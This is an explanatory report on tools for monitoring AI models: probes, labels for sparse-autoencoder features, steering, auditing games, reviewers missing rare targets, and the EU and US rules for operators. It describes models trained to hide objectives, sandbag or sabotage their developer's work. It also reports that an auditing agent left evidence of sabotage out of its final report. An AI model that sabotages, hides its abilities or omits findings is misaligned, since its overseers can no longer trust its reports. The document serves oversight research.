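Developers often report a high AUC for a probe. As *Probing is not enough* points out, this shows that the probe can separate two sets of examples, but not whether the signal it reads influences the model's behaviour. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, a direction in the activations distinguished cases where a model recognised an evaluation from cases where it didn't, with an AUC of about 0.83, but steering along that direction recovered less than 5% of the behaviour.

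Whether a signal influences a behaviour or merely accompanies it matters more for steering than for monitoring. A monitor can work well with a signal that merely accompanies the behaviour, just as a doctor can use a fever to detect an infection, but the two may stop occurring together after the model or its inputs change. Somebody who wants to change the behaviour needs a signal that influences it.

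Defenders of the pragmatic approach reply that a tool doesn't have to be fully understood to be useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, recommends tying research to a task with measurable results, so that researchers find out when they are fooling themselves. The probe in the Gemini system was useful despite making many mistakes, because the probe and the language model together did better than the language model alone.

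In the same reply, a co-author of the Gemini paper says he or she thinks people who need to classify something should usually choose a language model over a probe. A probe makes more sense when a language model would cost too much, or when the text doesn't contain the evidence. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks of the second kind. Even a mediocre probe could help on these, because both human reviewers and language models with carefully optimised instructions often did no better than chance.

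The objection therefore seems much stronger for deception than for cyberattack requests, where Google can have experts label thousands of prompts and count the errors. An operator can reasonably treat a high score from a deception probe as a reason to investigate, but shouldn't treat a low score as evidence that the model is honest.

### How features get their labels

SAE features start out unlabeled. To label one, researchers usually run a lot of text through the model and pick out the passages that activate the feature most strongly. A person or a language model then describes what those passages have in common.

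The passages that activate a feature most strongly may not be typical of what it responds to. Suppose a feature is labeled "phone numbers" because its top 20 passages all contain British phone numbers. At lower activation levels, it might also respond to order numbers and dates, and it might not respond to Japanese phone numbers at all. An operator who relied on the label to explain an ordinary alert would be misled.

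An operator can check a feature's label by collecting passages that activate the feature to different degrees, from strongly to not at all. A colleague who sees only the label and the passages then predicts which ones activate the feature. If the predictions are poor, the label is too broad, too narrow or wrong.

A feature's label can also name the right topic but mislead people about what the feature does. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active in discussions of gender bias and whose automatic label was "Gender bias awareness". When the researchers raised its setting from −5 to 5, the model's gender-bias score rose by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%, although an operator might expect from the label that turning the feature up would make the model less biased.

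Anthropic suggested that the steered model may have overemphasized gender. It also noted that its automatic labels described the topics of the passages where a feature was active, which doesn't establish whether the feature increases or reduces bias.

Newer tools produce whole descriptions instead of short labels, but the same caution applies. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, one copy of a model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training anyway. In their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they also checked their findings with other methods, which an operator who has only the descriptions can't do.

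### Steering and its side effects

Anthropic's 2024 evaluation is also one of the clearest early tests of steering. The researchers changed the model's activations by adding a multiple of a feature's direction:

new activation = old activation + k × feature direction

The researchers tried values of k between −20 and 20 for 29 features related to social bias and politics. Between −5 and 5, the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions changed fairly little. Outside that range it fell sharply, and at extreme settings the model could become unusable. To the researchers' surprise, the useful range was the same for all 29 features. An operator still shouldn't assume it would be the same for another model.

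Side effects also appeared within the useful range. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while turning up a feature for immigration itself changed that share by only about 4%. By contrast, turning up a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7%, without lowering accuracy on the bias test.

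The tests were multiple-choice and covered 29 features out of millions, on a model that Anthropic has long since replaced. In a small comparison, changing the model's written instructions was about as precise as steering. Instructions are much easier to write and undo, so an operator should probably try them first.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering a model towards refusing harmful requests also made it refuse harmless ones more often. The model's factual recall and reasoning also got worse.

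A later paper, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), compared the effects of steering on models before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped answers, as intended. In fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated answers, and the overall scores did not show the difference. A setting that works on one version of a model may therefore do something else on the next.

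*Mind the coherence gap* compared written instructions with Auto Steer, a Goodfire method that chooses steering settings automatically, and found that the steered model had trouble producing coherent text. A client would probably notice incoherent text quickly, but might not notice that a customer-service model that now refuses fewer reasonable requests has also become easier to manipulate.

In 2026, Goyal and Daumé proposed three checks for side effects of this kind. For the customer-service model, the first would test whether it still writes fluently and answers unrelated questions, the second whether it still refuses harmful requests, and the third whether it still refuses them when users phrase them in unfamiliar ways. Goyal and Daumé note that such evaluations remain limited, particularly for behaviours closely related to the one the operator wants to change.

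No organisation appears to have published an account of using steering to control a live product. Golden Gate Claude was a public demonstration. Ember, which Goodfire launched in December 2024, came closest to a commercial product. According to Contrary Research, it let clients adjust a model's features through a hosted programming interface. That shows that steering was for sale, but not that a client used it in a live product. Goodfire has also described working with Haize Labs, a company that tests AI models, to find a model's weaknesses using steering. Side effects matter less in that kind of work because no customer depends on the steered model's answers.

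Some companies may use steering without announcing it. Until one of them publishes its experience, there is no public record of how often an operator has to adjust a setting or how long a side effect can go unnoticed.

### Checks an operator can run

The first check is to run the tool on a sample of the client's own data, with labels that people have agreed on. A single random sample isn't enough, because rare kinds of input may hardly appear in it. The Gemini researchers would not have found the failure on long prompts if they had tested only short ones. A client should therefore test long inputs, each language, conversations with several turns, and harmless messages that resemble real cases, and record a separate error rate for each.

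The test should also include data from a source that nobody used to build the tool. *When benchmarks lie* describes a security team that tests its malicious-prompt classifier on data unlike its training data. A client could do something similar by withholding all the messages from one product or one month from training. If it divides one collection at random instead, the test messages will closely resemble the training messages, and the result will probably be too optimistic.

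The second check is calibration, which tests whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a real case. The operator groups messages by score, has someone label a sample from each group, and counts the real cases. If only 20 of 100 labeled messages with scores near 0.9 are real cases, the operator should treat 0.9 as a 20% chance.

Even a probe that was well calibrated in training can be far off in use, because real cases are usually much rarer there. If nothing else has changed, the operator can correct for this using odds:

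odds in use = odds from the score × (odds of a real case in use ÷ odds of a real case in training)

Suppose half the training examples were real cases, so the odds there were 1 to 1. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of messages in deployment are real cases, the starting odds are 1 to 99. The corrected odds are 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. This correction matters most when people read the score as a probability or use it to set priorities. When the tool only decides whether to raise an alert, the operator can rely on recall and the false-positive rate measured at the chosen threshold.

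The third check compares the tool with something simpler, such as a keyword search, a list of patterns, or a small language model with written instructions. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a probe that recognised reward hacking almost perfectly in examples it had not seen. But the hack was copying a value from the prompt, which anyone could spot by reading the answer, and a simple pattern search could also have found it. A small fine-tuned model was likewise a strong alternative to Rakuten's client-run filter.

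The comparison should record which cases each tool catches, with both set to the same false-positive rate. If a keyword search finds 270 of 300 real cases, a probe finds 285, and 265 of these are the same, the probe adds 20 cases but misses 5 that the search catches. The totals alone show only a net gain of 15. The client could run both tools and accept some extra false alarms, or decide that 20 more cases don't justify maintaining a probe.

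The fourth check is to repeat the tests whenever the model changes. An old probe may run on the new model's activations without an error, because the vectors can have the same length even when their numbers no longer mean the same thing. Feature labels and steering settings need retesting for the same reason.

A retrained probe still needs to be tested. The Gemini researchers trained each design 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. For one of the less stable designs, the typical probe had a combined error rate of 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for the probe that did best on the validation data. A client that retrains a probe only once may therefore install one of the less accurate ones. It is safer to train several, choose the best using one set of labelled examples, and test it on another.

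If the old model is still available, the operator can run both versions on the same messages and read those where the two probes disagree. Reading 120 disagreements from 10,000 messages, at a minute each, would take two hours. This comparison would reveal most changes in the tool's behaviour, but not the cases that both versions miss, so the client still needs its labelled sample. The client should add new messages to that sample regularly, because a tool that engineers keep adjusting to pass the same test will eventually pass it but do worse on everything else.

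## Experiments on people who read the tools

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a tool that works correctly. Researchers have studied such mistakes in experiments, but mostly with older tools and participants who don't monitor AI models for a living. The results are therefore better evidence about how people read scores and explanations in general than about any current monitor.

### Data scientists and explanation tools

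*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists could use explanation tools to find faults in a model and its data. These tools draw charts of how much each input, such as a person's age, contributed to a prediction. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built those problems into an exercise for 11 participants, using US census data from 1994 and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

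| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average | 4 |
| Duplicate labels | Gave federal employees three different job labels | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary groups | Sorted weekly working hours into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Old data | Asked whether the model would work on current data | 10 |
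| Too few examples | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

Even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem, participants noticed only about 2.5 of the six on average. They did best on the problem of old data, which the question itself pointed to. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

One participant saw a chart in which being 38 seemed to raise a person's income and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart correctly showed what the model had learned from the altered data, but the participant mistakenly assumed the same was true of people's incomes in the real world.

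Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident in the model than the others were, but they were about as confident in the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying it.

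Only 5.6% of the survey participants could accurately describe the scores on the chart explaining a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for the chart ranking the inputs overall. They could not explore the data themselves and had nothing to lose from a bad decision, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

### Seeing how a model works

If people misread explanations, a simpler model with nothing hidden might seem safer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone who had the model saw the same predictions for ordinary apartments, but only some saw its formula, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

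People who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions more accurately. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a longer list of inputs and no formula, even though following the model would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

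The reason is probably information overload, which led people to study the formula and overlook the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, a note about the unusual layout almost eliminated the difference. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people who saw it in the first two experiments.

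A monitoring team could make both changes with little effort. The software could flag what is unusual about a session, and operators could write down their own judgement before they see the score. The second change fits the results of Bono's phishing trial, in which analysts caught more of the agent's mistakes when they hadn't seen its verdict. But the participants in the price-estimation experiment were laypeople, so a team should test the changes on its own alerts.

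### Reading a model's reasoning

Operators who read transcripts often look at the chain of thought to find out why a model acted as it did. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people can do this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve school mathematics problems and showed the reasoning to 80 university graduates. In each of 50 questions, participants chose which of four earlier sentences would have changed a marked sentence if removed. The researchers had found the answers by removing each earlier sentence and letting the model continue.

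Participants answered 29% of the questions correctly, when guessing would have given 25%, and nobody reached 50%. Even when at least half of the participants chose the same answer, which happened on half the questions, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

One question, which states that James runs 60 metres in each sprint, shows why the task is so hard. The model's reasoning repeats this fact and later includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." That later sentence depended on an earlier one, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing the repetition changed nothing because the number was still in the question, but most readers would probably guess that the later sentence depends on the repetition.

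The test is therefore partly about wording, since removing a sentence changed what the model wrote next but not necessarily its final answer. The results are a reason to doubt causal explanations, such as an operator's note that an agent deleted accounts because it had noticed a deadline. They don't show that people would overlook a plan to delete files if the model wrote one down. The layout of the reasoning may matter too. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that even accurate reasoning can make errors hard for users to find.

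### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model to test whether auditors who don't know what the fault is can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams in Anthropic's 2025 game found the model's hidden objective, a form of reward hacking.

Four teams are too few to show which skills or tools led to success, and nobody can replay the game after learning the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI agents play it many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), single agents found the objective in 13% of attempts. They often failed because they fixated on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and software combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Current agents may do much better.

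Success depended heavily on access to tools for reading the model's internals and a search tool for its training data. A client of a closed model normally has neither, so hiring a skilled auditor would not be enough. Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes struggled in ways people wouldn't, for example by losing track of a long investigation. The tools that helped the agents most may not be the most helpful to people.

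Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee success either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a human team had deception probes and 160 person-hours to judge whether each of five models was hiding its abilities. The team misjudged four of them and found the probes' results hard to trust.

A person working with an AI agent did much better in an easier game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without trying to hide it, and added two harmless models. An automated agent generated and summarised about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the models, and classified all five correctly.

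The agent's overall report identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent left this evidence out when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. An operator who receives only an AI investigator's final report could therefore miss something the investigator had already found. The result comes from one expert and saboteurs that made no effort to hide, so it doesn't show how a less experienced auditor would do against a deceptive model.

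### Whether a good tool helps its user

A tool can do well in its own test and still fail to help the person or agent using it. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 tool set-ups on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the results:

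| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user, and it may reveal things that it hides in conversation. The agent gained nothing from text completion when it operated the tool alone, but it gained a lot when a helper model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results. But on the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved the success rate by more than about two percentage points.

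The agents failed to benefit from useful tools for several reasons. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. Some tools also produced false leads that wasted the agents' time. Steering towards honesty, for example, often made models admit to faults they didn't have. In other cases the agent had good evidence but couldn't work out what it meant. An SAE picked up features about programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked only general questions about coding and puzzles.

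SAEs did help in some cases. One of the models trained on documents describing their hidden behaviour was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and in 1 of 16 without an SAE.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger agent might have made better use of the tools. But in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used stronger models and a different test, and found no benefit. They looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models instead of training models to behave unexpectedly. In 26 of 30 attempts, for instance, Gemma 3 misread a short program that picks random numbers. When the researchers changed two names in the program from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

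An AI agent then read each transcript and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools: an SAE, a tool that answers questions about activations, or Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool for describing activations in words. None of these made the predictions more accurate overall, although all three had helped agents in earlier auditing games. The researchers found that the written descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never stated that one led to the other.

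This is a serious problem for anyone choosing a tool because it did well at finding planted faults. An operator who can rerun the model may learn more by changing the prompt, and a full investigation of this kind cost only $1 to $2.

People get mixed results from AI help too. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to make an AI shopping assistant misbehave, with and without help from AI agents. With help, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted the AI's assessment of a response and its draft report with little change.

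The agents therefore made people better at finding possible failures, but may have made them less careful in judging what they found. In interviews, four practitioners who might use such reports wanted to know what the audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after fixing the problem. They also wanted someone to evaluate the auditing agents.

### Rare targets

Reviewers may also miss real cases because they see so few. Vision researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner brought it to the field's attention in 2005. People searching an image for something are much more likely to miss it if it seldom appears. In an artificial baggage-screening task, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people miss four times as large a share of the targets, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences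 predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when 10% of images or fewer contain a target, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets. Studies have also found the effect in trained searchers, including radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

Inattention is part of the explanation. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials, using 60 volunteers, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. People may also demand more evidence before they report something rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a shift in the person's criterion, or mental threshold.

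Such a shift can be quite rational. Suppose an operator forms an impression of how suspicious each session looks. Across harmless sessions the impressions follow a bell curve around 0, and across real cases they follow one around d, both with a standard deviation of 1. If b is the share of real cases, and a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is

cut-off = d/2 + ln((1 − b) / (k·b)) / d

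With d at 2, half the cases real, and misses and false alarms equally bad, the best cut-off is 1 and the operator misses 16% of real cases. If only 1% of cases are real, the best cut-off rises to 3.3 and the operator misses 90% of the real ones. That cut-off is badly suited to finding dangerous agents, but it minimises total mistakes. A manager who grades operators on the percentage of alerts they judge correctly therefore encourages them to miss real cases. If a miss is instead 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off returns to 1.

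Rewards can partly counteract the effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, although rarity still had more influence than reward.

Most other remedies have not worked well. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only one worked, which was inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, and it also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra cases among the images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. A monitoring team that already has a second reader for each serious alert may therefore gain little from planting cases to keep people attentive, though it would still need planted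 cases to measure what it misses.

The relevant rate for an operator is the share of alerts that are real, not the share of sessions that are. In the staffing example, adding a second automated stage raised this share from about 0.09% to about 7%. The second stage might therefore make operators more attentive as well as save them time.

No one appears to have tested this effect with agent transcripts, which take minutes to read and contain more context than an X-ray image. The effect could be weaker there, but it is still a reason to be cautious about published accuracy figures. Real threats made up a fifth of the emails in Bono's trial and a third of the cases in Moosmann and colleagues' test. Analysts who see one real threat in thousands of alerts may do worse than the participants in these studies.

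### What operators need to know

An operator could know how the tool works, how the monitored model works, or the domain, meaning the work the model does and what its users allow. The experiments provide only limited evidence about each kind of knowledge.

The best evidence about knowledge of the tool comes from Kaur and colleagues. Participants who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This doesn't prove that knowing the tool made them more careful, because experienced people differ from beginners in other ways. All the participants had access to a tutorial, but most still couldn't explain the charts. The tools were assigned at random, and participants given charts of a simpler kind of model read them more accurately than those given SHAP, a popular tool for explaining complicated models. A company may therefore get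 more from a clearer display than from another hour of training.

In these experiments, knowing more about the model mostly didn't help people. In the apartment experiments, people randomly assigned to see the formula were worse at correcting a large mistake. In the test of reasoning texts, people with a background in science or technology scored 28% and others 30%, and familiarity with reasoning models made no difference. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek's reasoning and 21% on Qwen's, so experience with one model may not transfer to the next. These results don't rule out a benefit from real expertise, since Levy and colleagues did not compare ordinary graduates with researchers who study models' internals.

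Domain knowledge has the most support from fieldwork, such as the case of the university analysts who recognised harmless network tunnels, but little from experiments. The closest experiment is probably the one with the note about the unusual apartment, which gave people a relevant fact about the case when they needed it. That experiment didn't test whether people who already knew the housing market would have done better.

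No published experiment appears to have trained one group of operators in how a probe works and another in what the agents are for, and then compared their decisions on the same alerts. A realistic version would take a lot of operator time. If 1% of the alerts were real, each operator would have to review about 2,000 alerts to see 20 real ones, which would take about 330 hours at ten minutes each.

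## What laws and workforce standards require

Lawmakers have had to write rules for operators without evidence of that kind. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. Most of the duties that concern operators apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or for certain sensitive tasks, such as ranking job applicants. A company's internal coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the people who monitor it may have few duties under the Act.

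According to the law firm Arthur Cox, draft guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, keep a system in the high-risk group even if a person approves every decision, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

### What the provider must make possible

Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and it may be a developer or a vendor. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, requires the provider to enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice problems, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*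 (2025), these people deal with the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity.

Making analysts aware of automation bias, such as by putting a warning next to every score, is probably a weak remedy for it. In Bono's trial, seeing the agent's verdict made analysts much worse at catching the phishing emails that it had wrongly cleared. Software that hides the verdict until analysts have recorded their own would probably help more, but Article 14 doesn't specifically require it.

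The system must also be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", which can take more than a stop button. If someone stops an agent while it is moving customer accounts between two databases, some accounts may be gone from the first but not yet in the second. The provider has to plan for this, because an operator with seconds to decide can't work it out alone. For instance, the provider could make the agent finish and check each copy before it deletes the original.

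Article 14 sets a minimum number of people in only one case. When a system uses biometric data, such as someone's face, to identify them at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the client acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

The provider must also supply instructions. Under the Commission's *Article 13*, these must include the system's accuracy, the measures used to test it, and any known circumstances that could change that accuracy. Where applicable, they must also help users interpret the output and the logs. A provider that knew its filter did worse on long messages would therefore have to disclose this. But it must describe its training and test data only "when appropriate", so a European hospital that bought a sepsis model might not learn that the vendor had used billing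 codes to define sepsis.

### What the client must do

The Commission's *Article 26* requires the client to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Authority matters because some SOC analysts could recognise an attack but had no permission to shut anything down.

The client must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the client has reason to believe the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first and then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's own reporting duties. A junior analyst on a night shift probably can't do all this alone, so the client should decide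 in advance who can suspend the system and who contacts the authority.

One weakness is that the client has to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. If the instructions don't tell a hospital to watch for a sudden rise in alerts, the hospital could follow them carefully and still miss a change like the one Covid-19 caused in the sepsis model.

The provider also has a monitoring duty under the Commission's *Article 72*, which requires it to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Some of that data may come from clients. Under the Act, therefore, the provider is meant to explain the tool to the client, and the client is meant to report back on how it behaves.

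### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26 but postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, none of the three applies.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for sensitive uses such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
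| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Commission's template for providers' monitoring plans | February 2, 2026 | September 2, 2027 |
| Article 4, on AI literacy | February 2, 2025 | Already applies, with weaker wording since July 27, 2026 |

The EU did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 72. However, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect yet.

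The requirement for a monitoring plan template has also become less strict. The original text, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to set the template in a binding act. The amended text requires only guidance that includes a template. Providers of hiring systems will have three months between the deadline for that guidance and the start of their main duties, instead of the original six.

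Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private company that installs a hiring system in November 2027 may therefore have to rely on its contract rather than the Act to get proper instructions and a way to stop the system. Replacing the language model inside such a system could end the exemption if it counts as a significant design change.

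Article 4 of the EU AI Act is the main duty that already applies to operators' employers, and it covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI in an informed way. They now have to "support the development" of that literacy, but needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual. The EU made the change on the grounds that the old duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular. That concern is fair for a shop that uses a chatbot, but the same weak rule covers a company whose staff monitor thousands of agents.

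### What the Act leaves open

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 defines competence or explains how to test for it. The Commission will have to publish guidelines on both articles. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) mention forthcoming guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers. Such guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

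Until then, an employer could create its own test. Suppose each operator judges 20 past alerts, half of them real, and needs 14 correct answers to pass. Someone who guesses has about a 6% chance of passing, while someone who is right 80% of the time has about a 91% chance. At ten minutes per alert, the test takes a little over three hours.

The employer would still have to decide whether 14 is good enough. It should also ask for the reasons behind each decision, since the analysts Moosmann and colleagues studied often made the right decision without identifying the actual cause. For alerts about deception, the employer may have no past cases with known answers.

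The Act also largely leaves open who pays when the provider and the client each have half of the information. Suppose a client notices that its hiring system has begun to give disabled applicants lower scores. The client has the applications, and the provider knows how it trained the model. The Act requires the client to report the problem and the provider to analyse performance data, but if finding the cause takes their staff 200 hours, only their contract can settle who pays for that time.

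Privacy rules make this investigation harder. Since July 2026, Article 4a has allowed clients to process sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. But one condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. The client would therefore have to do that part of the analysis itself, possibly with a method the provider supplies, and share only results that don't reveal anyone's sensitive data.

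The Act is more specific about companies further up the supply chain. If a vendor supplies a monitoring tool that becomes part of a high-risk system, the vendor and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. In 2026 the EU added fines for breaking this rule. The rule exempts free open-source tools, but not general-purpose AI models. It doesn't cover the contract between the provider and the client that uses the finished system.

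A client can also become a provider, for instance by turning a general-purpose chatbot into a hiring system. The chatbot's original provider must then tell the client about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

If a developer sells a hiring system built on its own model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the developer, and a national authority normally supervises the client. A national authority that suspects the developer of breaking the Act can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. That delay may be acceptable for a fine, but it is far too long for an operator who needs an alert explained.

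### Bank supervision in the United States

Banks have had to manage errors in statistical models for much longer. American regulators issued guidance on this in 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance is more precise than the AI Act about the people who check a model. It calls their work "effective challenge" and says they should have the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed.

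Suppose a vendor tells a bank that its fraud detector has a recall of 90%, but a reviewer finds that it catches only 140 of 200 confirmed frauds from the bank's own records, or 70%. The reviewer needs expertise to choose a fair sample of frauds. Independence matters because a reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the detector may be tempted to explain the difference away. If the reviewer lacks the influence to delay the launch or get the threshold lowered, the finding may change nothing. The interviewee whose colleagues wouldn't tell her what they would do about a bad groundedness score seems to have lacked this influence.

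The guidance also gives the client most of the responsibility for a vendor's model. A bank should understand the model's design and development data, validate it (usually before first use), and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, it should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use. The regulators accept that vendors may keep code and data secret, but still expect banks to check the model. The AI Act, by contrast, will require providers to disclose certain information. Clients would benefit from both kinds of rule, because validating a tool properly takes information about it and someone who will use that information.

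Bank regulators also want banks to consider risks across all their models, including the risk that several models depend on the same data or assumptions. A team that runs two monitors would apply this by testing whether both miss the same cases, as well as measuring each one's recall.

The guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for it. It still covers other AI models that turn data into numerical estimates. An activation probe arguably fits that description, so a bank might have to apply the guidance to the probe but not to the agent it monitors. A monitor that uses a language model to read transcripts would presumably be excluded too. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones, so the exclusion may change.

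The guidance isn't enforceable either. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They base the guidance on 15 years of supervision and on industry comments, but present no comparison of banks with and without reviewers of this kind. The method also works best when a bank later learns whether its model was right, as it often does with fraud when a customer disputes a payment. A bank has no such record for checking a deception probe.

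### Workforce frameworks

Employers that want to define terms like "competence" in a job description can consult workforce frameworks, which list the tasks, knowledge and skills for many kinds of job. The best-known one for cybersecurity in the United States is the NICE framework, which NIST's *NICE Framework Latest Updates* describes as a common language for uses such as training, hiring and workforce planning.

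NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) lists what people should know and be able to do in AI security, with 70 statements about knowledge and only 20 about skills. The list covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, which is broader than model monitoring. Someone could know a lot about attacks on AI and still not know how to judge whether an agent had permission to delete an account.

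This list is a competency area, which describes ability in a subject rather than a job. In June 2025 NIST noted that AI might also require new or revised work roles, which do describe jobs. The next version, *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), added one new role, but it covers managing cybersecurity risks in the supply chains of technology products. A person in that role might examine a monitoring vendor before the client signs a contract, but probably wouldn't read the monitor's alerts.

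NIST has also been deleting statements it considers too broad, including "Skill in developing technical reports". A useful statement for operators would be much narrower, such as the ability to record what caused an alert and the evidence for that conclusion.

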